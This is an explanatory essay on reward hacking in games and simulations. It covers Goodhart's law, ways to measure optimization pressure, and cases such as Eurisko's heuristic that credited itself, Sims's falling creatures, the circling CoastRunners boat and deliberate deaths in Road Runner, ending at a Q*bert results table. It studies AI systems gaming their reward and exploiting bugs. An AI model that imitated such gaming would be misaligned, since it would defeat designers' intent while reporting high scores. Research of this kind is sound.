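# How reward functions in games and simulations failed under stronger optimizers

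## Rewards, proxies and how optimization is measured

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a high score under the rule a designer wrote but defeats the designer's purpose. Reports of it go back to the early 1980s, starting with programs that evolved their own rules. Later reports involve agents that learned video games, board games and robot control, and now language models. Programs had to search much harder in some cases than in others before reward hacking appeared, and for some rewards nobody has yet seen it happen.

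Most of the cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and takes an action, such as a button press. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. An episode is one run, such as a single game, and ends when the game is over or a time limit runs out.

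A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does. The sum of these numbers over an episode is the return, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return. Many algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so earlier rewards count for more. Evolutionary methods score whole policies with a fitness function, keep the best and vary them. A fitness function does the same job as a reward function and fails in the same ways.

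The intended objective, or true reward, is what designers want. They can seldom write it down exactly, so they train on a proxy reward, which is easier to measure and usually correlates with the true reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Such a mismatch between proxy and objective is called reward misspecification. It often comes from a shaping reward, which is extra reward that designers give for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn.

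Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the law predicts that training an agent on an imperfect proxy at first improves its performance on the true objective, but past some point makes it worse.

A proxy reward's tolerance is the amount of optimization that can be applied to it before the true reward starts to fall. Overoptimization is training beyond that point. Not every imperfect proxy has such a point. In small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward drop in 19.3% of their experiments.

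### Three failures that look alike

Collections of reward-hacking stories tend to mix failures with different causes:

- The best policy under the proxy is a bad one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded a traffic agent for high average speed, and large models learned to stop their own cars on the on-ramp for good, so that nobody on the highway had to slow down.
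- The simulator has a bug. Some agents that Pan and colleagues rewarded for surviving without shooting in the Atari game River Raid found an error that freezes the plane at the start of the level while the clock runs on.
- A weak agent sits in a sub-optimal loop. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, describe an agent in the game Bank Heist that collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out, although better play scores far more.

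An optimizer here is the whole process that searches for reward, including the learning algorithm, the model, the computing power and the training time. A stronger one should worsen failures caused by bad maxima and simulator bugs, and make sub-optimal loops rarer. Where the proxy's maximum is bad, a stronger optimizer gets closer to it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poor algorithm may miss an intricate unintended solution and end up nearer to what the designer wanted. Bugs work similarly, because high reward from a bug counts in training like any other reward, and a wider search is more likely to find the actions that trigger it. Optimizer strength matters less for bugs, though, since a weak agent can stumble on an easy one. Unlike a bad maximum, a bug can be fixed in the code without changing the reward.

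The Bank Heist agent, by contrast, is stuck in a loop that earns less of its training reward than it could get by leaving, so better exploration should both end the loop and raise the reward. Pan and colleagues list this loop and similar ones in other Atari games as reward hacking. That label seems to me to misidentify the cause, or at least to be unhelpful, because the loop is evidence of a weak learner and provides almost no evidence about how much optimization the game score can take.

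Telling the cases apart requires knowing which number the training maximized. Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Bowling their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. Ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1, while knocking the pins down one by one brings many small rewards. Avoiding strikes and spares is weak play by the game's score but the best policy under the clipped reward, so a stronger optimizer would do it more reliably.

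All of this differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent still learns a wrong goal that happened to fit the training episodes (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*).

### An invented boat race

Suppose a designer wants a boat to finish a course. The boat can either sail the course and cross the finish line at step 100, earning 300 points and ending the episode, or turn into a side channel and stay there, circling through a ring of targets and earning 2 points per step from step 20 until time runs out.

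With a limit of 150 steps, circling earns 2 × (150 − 20) = 260 points, less than the 300 earned by finishing. With a limit of 400 steps, circling earns 2 × (400 − 20) = 760 points, while finishing still earns 300. The two earn the same at a limit of 170 steps, where 2 × (170 − 20) = 300.

A video of a circling boat is not enough to tell what went wrong, because the best policy depends on the step limit, even though both races offer the same points. Under the 150-step limit, circling scores 40 points less than the best available policy. A weak agent can easily fall into it because the targets start giving points at step 20, while the finish gives none until the boat has steered correctly for 100 steps. More training should help the agent find the better policy. Under the 400-step limit, circling is the better policy, so more training should produce fewer boats that finish.

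Discounting also lowers the crossover, from 170 steps to about 133 with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The 300 points at step 100 are then worth about 110, and 130 steps of circling under the 150-step limit are worth about 118, so circling returns more than finishing at a limit where finishing returned more without discounting.

If the boat can leave the channel and the finish line is 80 steps from the targets, the best policy without discounting is to circle until 80 steps remain and then finish on the last one. This earns 400 points under the shorter limit and 900 under the longer. The result satisfies a designer who only wanted the boat to finish, but one who wanted a fast race gets the slowest finish the time limit allows. The agent also has to learn more than either simple policy required. The example simplifies a real case in the game CoastRunners, where the boat circled for points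 and lost every race, so *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) scores its true reward as always 0.

Atari researchers disagree about time limits. Toromanoff and colleagues report that most recent work had stopped episodes after 30 minutes of play and some after 5, a difference that alone changes the score sixfold in games where the agent never dies. They recommend no limit in principle (100 hours in practice), but would end an episode after five minutes without reward. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) defends the 30-minute limit, partly because agents in games such as Kangaroo can circle forever. The five-minute cut-off would not stop a loop that keeps producing reward. The choice of limit can change which policy is best, as in the boat race, so a claim about an Atari reward is incomplete unless it states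 the limit.

### Yardsticks for optimization pressure

Measuring how much optimization a reward withstood requires measuring how hard the optimizer searched for high reward. For game-playing agents, researchers usually count frames or episodes. A standard Atari run of 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play. Episodes are a rougher unit because one may last seconds and another hours.

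The number of game frames used in training measures how much experience an algorithm gets, but not how well it learns from that experience. In the game Asteroids, an improved algorithm tested by Toromanoff and colleagues learned to play indefinitely in all five of its training runs, while its predecessor failed to do so in all five of its own. They also trained a single learner on ten copies of a game running in parallel, stopping after the same number of learning updates as in their one-copy runs. The parallel set-up used 1.2 billion frames, about six times as many as the one-copy set-up, and scored 274,491 in the game Asterix, compared with 28,015.

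Researchers using evolutionary algorithms measure optimization by the number of policies evaluated, roughly the population size times the number of generations. This works well for blind search, but it ignores how much earlier results guide the choice of later policies. A thousand random policies and a thousand bred from the best of each previous batch give the same count, although breeding optimizes the reward much more strongly.

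Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the size of the set of policies an agent can in effect search. They vary it mainly by changing model size, using parameter count as a proxy for the range of policies a model can represent. Because larger models are not always more capable, they also vary training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations as a check. In language models, size can matter less than expected. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same learned reward, and the true score peaked after almost the same amount of change in both. They tested no other sizes.

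KL divergence measures how much the trained policy has changed from the starting policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, and it is expressed in nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates this with a policy that keeps drawing from the starting policy until an output falls in some chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the natural logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands in the set. Restricting outputs to a set with a 16% chance therefore gives a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats.

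The simplest optimizer to measure this way is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one the reward scores highest. The usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of the best of n draws from a single draw is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which can be derived by ranking all possible outputs from worst to best. Let u, between 0 and 1, be an output's place in the ranking. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, so its probability density is 1, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that second density over best-of-n draws, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

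| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | Set with the same KL, as a share of single draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

Going from 6 to 10 nats by brute-force selection takes sixty times as many draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which amounts to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely appears twice among the n draws, which is a fair assumption for long texts but a poor one for a game with a handful of possible moves.

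KL divergence is a good measure for comparing runs of the same optimizer, but a poor one for comparing different optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or the same degree of overoptimization. They explain that KL can overstate optimization, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and can understate it, because a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour while adding very little KL. When they compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike.

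An agent's KL divergence from random play does not measure how well it plays. For an Atari agent choosing among 18 actions at each step, any fixed sequence of 100 actions has a KL divergence of 100 × ln 18, or about 289 nats, from uniformly random play, whether it wins the game or steers into a wall.

Keeping the KL divergence from the starting policy to a few nats does not guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed (enormous errors are rare, but not vanishingly so), some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. A penalty on KL divergence does not prevent this, because moving a small amount of probability onto the outputs with the largest errors adds little KL divergence and can raise the average reward enormously.

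## Early evolved programs and shaped rewards, 1981 to 1999

Computing time is the only available measure of optimizer strength for the earliest well-documented cases. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won a national war-game tournament with a fleet that came largely from his program Eurisko. The program searched for new concepts in a field and for heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding more concepts. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports results in eight fields, including set theory and chip design, but the fleets are the best known.

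### Eurisko's fleets and its self-crediting heuristic

In the game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Tactics matter little because the designs of the two fleets mostly determine who wins.

Lenat started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, each carrying one huge gun. The program changed the design, simulated battles between fleets, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules to guide later changes. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. By 1982 Eurisko had run for 1,300 hours, enough for between 2,600 and 39,000 battles. This was a tiny sample of the possible fleets, since a single ship has about 50 parameters with about ten values each. Lenat also guided the search by hand, deleting heuristics he thought wrong and rewarding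 those he liked after about every 12 hours of running time. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko the rest.

Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. Most opponents had about twenty giant ships. A giant ship sank about one ship per exchange of fire, however big its gun, so in a typical first exchange Eurisko's side lost 15 ships and the opponent lost 5. That left 81 ships against 15, and after four exchanges Eurisko's side had 46 ships against one.

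Other features of the fleet exploited details of the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 82 to 10. Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also included one tiny ship that almost no weapon could hit. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs. The battle would then in effect start again, and he could repeat this until he was winning. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

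The organisers then changed the rules, banning the repair of damaged ships among other things. These changes opened new loopholes, and Eurisko won the 1982 tournament with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour.

Whether this was reward hacking depends on whose objective one takes. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and more search brought him closer to that. The organisers wanted rules under which sensible fleets win, so for them the same search found a winning fleet that the rules should not have favoured. The game's designers had looked for the best fleet with linear programming, a standard optimization method, and arrived at about twenty giant ships. Most human entrants reasoned by analogy with real warfare and built similar fleets. The rules therefore worked under those two optimizers but failed under Lenat's search, which had, as he notes, few preconceptions about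 what a good fleet looks like.

Eurisko also exploited one of Lenat's own measures, a score of up to 1,000 called Worth that tracked how useful each heuristic had been. A heuristic labelled H59 quickly reached 999, and at first Lenat could not see why. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard written there. He finally moved some of the code into a small layer that the rest of the program could not modify. H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, so the credit system had failed after very little optimization.

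The evidence for H59 is Lenat's own account, although the tournaments had witnesses. He kept the source code private and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code had turned up in a Stanford archive. seveno4 has since published a version, in *EURISKO*, that runs on a revived form of the original programming system. Other people can now look for behaviour like H59's.

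### Evolved creatures and a player that exhausted memory

Many of the stories about evolved programs come from one collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The organisers asked for anecdotes on the mailing lists of digital evolution, the field that breeds programs and simulated organisms. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The accounts are first-hand, because the people behind each chosen submission became co-authors. The stories are good evidence of how fitness functions fail, but poor evidence of how often they fail, because the organisers were picking what they called a "greatest hits" collection and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

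Lehman and colleagues sort the anecdotes into four categories:

- Misspecified fitness functions, where the measure rewards something other than what the experimenter had in mind.
- Unintended debugging, where evolution exploits an error in software or hardware, such as a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert.
- Exceeded expectations, where evolution finds a better solution than the experimenter thought possible.
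- Convergence with biology, where the solution resembles one found in nature.

The first two categories correspond to bad maxima and simulator bugs, and the last two are not failures. No category covers sub-optimal loops, probably because a search that gets stuck rarely surprises anyone.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that moved their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel further.

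A rough calculation shows why tall bodies did well. When a rigid pole of height h topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves forward h/2. Averaged over ten seconds, that is a speed of h/20 per second, so a pole 10 metres tall scores half a metre per second without controlling any joints, and one twice as tall scores double. Over a life of 100 seconds, the same fall would score a tenth as much, while a steady walker's average would stay the same. A longer life would therefore have helped, as the step limit does in the boat race, but a taller pole could have made up the loss. Sims used a better fix, which gave each creature time to use up the energy stored in its starting pose before scoring began.

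Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in the physics code. The simulator advanced time in small steps with Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant within each step. This causes errors that build up when motion is fast. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and shot through the water. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air. After the experimenters patched these errors, evolution produced many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

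In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote conventional search programs, but one entered an evolved neural network whose output units could express very large coordinates. Evolution favoured networks that won, and they won by opening on a very distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

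Lehman and colleagues report no fix for this exploit. The obvious fixes would be to change the opponents' code or limit the coordinates. The move was legal on an infinite board, so a student who only wanted to win had no reason to object, much like Lenat. The exploit also depended on an incidental design choice, because evolution could not have found it if the network had been able to select only nearby squares.

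Other repairs in the collection were less successful than Sims's. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, with fitness equal to the greatest height reached by the centre of gravity. Some runs produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then based fitness on how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot up and fell head first, scoring nearly ten times higher without jumping. The second measure still increased with body length, so it rewarded tall bodies, whereas Sims's change removed the energy that a falling tower relied on.

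William Punch and his physicist collaborators used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched their energy model, it produced another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up.

Some simulator bugs took hardly any search to find. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a fitness function that favoured low mechanical stress. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero. Lehman and colleagues don't report the number of evaluations for any of these cases, so the amount of search each fitness function withstood can be compared only in rough terms such as "almost immediately".

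### The bicycle and the soccer robots

Shaping rewards also caused problems early on. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list several experiments from the 1990s that used them, in which robots learned to press keys or forage in groups.

The best-known failure came from a simulated bicycle at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. At first the agent only had to stay upright. It received the bicycle's tilt, the position of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling. As Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres, and an agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance. Training stopped once it could balance for 1,000 seconds. This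 reward was hard to exploit because the agent could avoid the punishment only by staying upright.

Riding to a particular place was harder, and Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, added reward for getting closer to the goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, because it earned reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer and received no penalty on the half that took it away.

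In a made-up example, the goal is 500 metres away and the agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 500 points and ends the episode. Riding in a circle 20 metres across earns 20 points per lap, so after 26 laps, or about 1.6 kilometres, the agent has 520 points and can keep earning. Without discounting, and with enough time, circling earns more than riding to the goal, however large the fixed reward for arriving.

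Discounting can make riding straight worth more than circling forever. Circling earns only 1/π, or 32%, as much per metre as riding straight, so its advantage comes entirely from rewards in the distant future. If discounting reduces a point earned at the end of the 500 metres to less than 68% of its value at the start, the straight ride is worth more and circling is a sub-optimal loop. The bicycle story is usually cited as an example of a bad maximum, but, as in the boat race, the circling alone does not show whether it maximized the reward.

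Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) told a similar story about a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The story is associated with David Andre and Astro Teller, who evolved a team of eleven programs for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition. Their paper, *Evolving Team Darwin United*, reports no such behaviour, and the fitness function it describes would have discouraged it, because a kick earned credit only if the ball rolled out of kicking range. The kicking term was also worth at most a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth a full point and a win was worth more.

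Andre and Teller ranked the terms this way because goals are too rare at first to learn from. Small credits for nearing the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponent's half guide a team that cannot yet score. These credits stop mattering once the team can score. A team that never learned to score might still hover near the ball, but this would be suboptimal, whereas hovering could be the best policy if touching the ball earned unlimited reward.

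### Potential-based shaping

Ranking rewards by importance works when the designer can keep the small ones small. Ng, Harada and Russell found a more general solution, in which the intermediate rewards can be as large as the designer likes. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state that expresses how promising the state is. For each move from a state s to a state s', the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the shaping reward

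F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potential the designer chooses, the best policy remains the same as without shaping.

The proof is a telescoping sum. Over three steps, from state s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(z) − Φ(s₀) remains, where z is the last state. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same holds for endless episodes when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, since γᵀ shrinks to zero. This total depends only on the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot change which policy is best.

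Without discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop that starts and ends in state s add up to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. With discounting, a loop of k steps yields (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if the potential is negative. But the loop also delays all later shaping rewards by k steps, which reduces their value from −Φ(s) to −γᵏΦ(s). The rewards from the loop and the delayed rewards add up to −Φ(s), the same total the agent would have received without the loop.

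Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, a bicycle riding in a circle 20 metres across now gains 20 points as it approaches the goal and loses 20 as it moves away, so laps earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bicycle that circles the goal forever at a distance of 500 metres receives 0.99 × (−500) + 500 = 5 points at every step. These rewards have a total discounted value of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points. The shaping rewards on a straight ride to the goal are also worth 500 points, so the ordinary reward for arriving determines which is better.

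The condition on final states is easy to get wrong. If a fall ends the episode and the designer leaves the potential there at minus the distance to the goal, the agent has a reason to fall closer to the goal. Without discounting, an agent that starts cycling 500 metres from the goal and falls 200 metres from it collects 300 points, while one that falls at the start collects none. Setting the potential to zero after any fall removes this incentive.

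The same method works for a soccer robot. Suppose the potential is 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the robot gains a point when it makes contact and loses it when it breaks contact, so vibrating against the ball earns no net reward. Some advice is harder to express as a number attached to a state, which limits how often designers can use the method.

A common kind of reinforcement learner estimates the return that each action will bring. If those estimates start at the potential, the learner makes the same updates as one that starts at zero and receives potential-based shaping rewards. Depending on how good the potential is, shaping can greatly reduce the exploration needed or add to it. The theorem applies only to the best policy, so a weak agent can still get stuck in a loop before reaching it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability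 in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to cover all reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

Lu and colleagues describe the original guarantee as applying to a single agent in a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The guarantee does not directly cover a soccer team whose opponents are also learning.

More importantly, the theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when that policy is bad. If Sims had added potential-based rewards for bending a joint or lifting a limb, a tower that achieved the highest average velocity by falling over would still have scored highest. Shaping also doesn't remove the incentive to exploit simulator bugs, because the theorem applies to the simulator as written, including its errors. A swimmer that draws free energy from integration errors earns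 its high score from the ordinary reward, so no choice of potential can remove its advantage.

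## Atari and other video-game scores, 2013 to 2026

Researchers who train agents on video games can use the game's score as the reward, whereas the bicycle and soccer researchers had to write their own. This became standard practice with the Arcade Learning Environment, a 2013 software package that runs more than 60 Atari 2600 games and sends every change in the score to the agent.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that games take little computation to simulate, often run faster than real time, and test perception, planning and navigation. Game designers have also spent years tuning levels and scoring to teach human players difficult skills. Because the score comes in the same form for every game, people testing general learning algorithms can have one program learn dozens of games without writing a reward for each.

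The score is still a proxy designed for human players, who know that climbing a ladder is probably good and touching a skull is probably bad, even if neither changes the score. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the plane fly for longer. The agents that Toromanoff and colleagues trained did not learn that fuel was useful and soon died.

### How clipping changed the objective

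Scores vary widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Neural networks learn through small adjustments that depend on the size of their errors, so a setting that works for one game can be far too large or too small for another. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned many Atari games with the same settings, avoided this problem by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1.

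If every reward in a game is at least 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the value of a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man as 25 points. A 1,600-point ghost is therefore worth 64 pellets, but the agent gets the same clipped reward for the ghost as for one pellet, so it should prefer two pellets to the ghost.

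Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a replacement for clipping called Pop-Art, which lets the agent learn from the real rewards. Pop-Art tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns that the network is learning to predict. It then trains the network on the rescaled target (Y − μ)/σ, where Y is the original target. Changing μ and σ would normally change all the network's predictions, so Pop-Art adjusts the last layer to compensate. If that layer turns its input h into wh + b, the prediction is σ(wh + b) + μ. When the statistics change to μ' and σ', the new weights are

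w' = (σ/σ')w and b' = (σb + μ − μ')/σ'.

Substituting these into σ'(w'h + b') + μ' gives back σ(wh + b) + μ, so every prediction stays the same.

Researchers compared Pop-Art with reward clipping on 57 games, using an improved version of DQN and 200 million frames per game. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping made eating a ghost worth no more to the agent than eating a pellet, while the agent trained with Pop-Art chased ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games.

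Restoring the real rewards did not always raise the score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, which limited them to considering the next dozen or so seconds, and the Pop-Art agent chose a large immediate reward at the expense of later ones.

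Later comparisons favored clipping. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the Atari games with eight runs per game, and clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art overall. They suggest that aiming to score often is a good rule of thumb in many Atari games, although in Centipede the clipped agent got stuck in poor play that the Pop-Art agent avoided. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, likewise think that collecting many rewards regardless of size suits the design of many of these games. The clipped score is a proxy for the game score, which is itself a proxy for playing well, but agents of that period often learned more easily from the clipped score.

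Bowling and Skiing are the clearest exceptions, and Schaul and colleagues say that clipping can make them impossible to solve. The Bowling agents that avoided strikes and spares were correctly following their clipped reward. Skiing imposes a large penalty at every step, and clipping reduces each one to −1.

Discounting may also have contributed to the trouble in Bowling. Hessel and colleagues trained one agent without discounting. It did very badly overall but beat Rainbow and Ape-X, two of the best agents of the time, at Bowling. The agent also used Pop-Art instead of reward clipping, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing the discount from the effect of removing the clipping.

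### CoastRunners

The best-known failure of a game score comes from CoastRunners, a non-Atari boat-racing game in which most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

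The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20 percent higher than human players' average.

OpenAI also reports that the CoastRunners agent scored more than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. This is better evidence that the reward had a bad maximum than the 20 percent figure alone, because the human players may have been trying to win the race rather than collect points. In Bank Heist, by contrast, the agent would have earned more by leaving its loop. Circling still may not have been the best policy in CoastRunners, since circling for most of the time and then finishing might have scored even more, as in the invented boat race.

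OpenAI's account does not name the learning algorithm or give the training time, number of runs or time limit, so we do not know how much optimization the score withstood. We know only that an ordinary agent of 2016 was strong enough to find the lagoon.

Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training agents on many kinds of games, so we can't infer anything about this case from the usual Atari time limits and clipping rules. Their point about the level's layout is more useful. Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage progress, unless the items reappear. The same scoring rule would probably not have produced a circling boat if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon.

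OpenAI suggested three repairs:

- The agent could imitate human players, since nearly all of them try to finish the course.
- People could judge the agent's episodes. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of feedback might have prevented the circling.
- The agent could train on many similar games and infer that finishing usually matters in a race. OpenAI warned that such an inference could itself go wrong, for example if an agent learned from games with mild penalties that driving off the road is never serious.

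The post doesn't report testing any of them. Potential-based shaping would not have solved the problem, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and in this game circling gave more reward than finishing.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe a trick that learning agents were already known to discover. The agent lets itself die at a precise moment on Level 1 so that it has to repeat part of the level. It does this because it has mastered Level 1 and earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to learn.

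Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy lowers the reward, even though some very different policy would earn more. An agent that stops dying on Level 1 arrives on Level 2 unprepared and scores less than before, so the learning algorithm steers it back towards dying. Playing on becomes worthwhile only after much practice on Level 2, which the agent rarely gets while it keeps returning to Level 1.

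Human scores in Road Runner suggest that the agent's exploit is a poor way to collect points. Toromanoff and colleagues list a world record of 2,038,100, compared with 7,845 for the human player whose scores researchers usually use as a baseline. The agent loses a life each time it replays part of the first level, so the exploit is very unlikely to be the best strategy. It looks like reward hacking because no designer wants an agent that kills itself for points, but the agent is also failing to maximize its own reward, so better exploration should end the exploit.

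The Road Runner agents in this study learned from the game's rewards divided by 100, without a cap, so the exploit isn't a side effect of clipping. It does depend on whether a training episode continues after the player loses a life. DQN and Rainbow ended each training episode at the first lost life, so points earned after a death didn't count. Doing the same in Road Runner would have removed the reason to die, but Toromanoff and colleagues advise against this practice because it gives the agent extra information about the game. Saunders and colleagues instead trained a classifier to block the deaths.

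### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies, and moves to the next round by changing the colour of every platform. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found two exploits in the game while testing whether a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s could compete with newer methods on eight Atari games.

The algorithm starts with a neural network of about 1.7 million randomly chosen parameters and repeats the following steps:

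1. It makes 798 copies of the network and adds random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Each copy plays one game.
3. The algorithm ranks the copies by score and keeps the best 50.
4. It moves the original network towards a weighted average of those 50, in which the best copy counts about 400 times as much as the fiftieth.

The algorithm doesn't clip or discount rewards, and it uses only the ranking of the scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran it three times on each game, using 400 processors for 10 hours per run. They label these results "5 hours" because 800 processors would have taken that long. They took their "1 hour" results after two hours of actual training or a billion frames, whichever came first. A run could include up to a few thousand updates, and a thousand updates would take about 800,000 games.

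For each result, the trained network played 30 games that differed only in a random number of idle moves, up to 30, at the start. The table gives the mean Q\*bert scores.

| Rank among the three runs | "1 hour" | "5 hours" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 |
| Second | 6,625 | 16,673 |
| Third | 5,850 | 5,137 |

The runs appear to be ranked separately at each point, so the 8,000 and the 263,242 may come from different runs.

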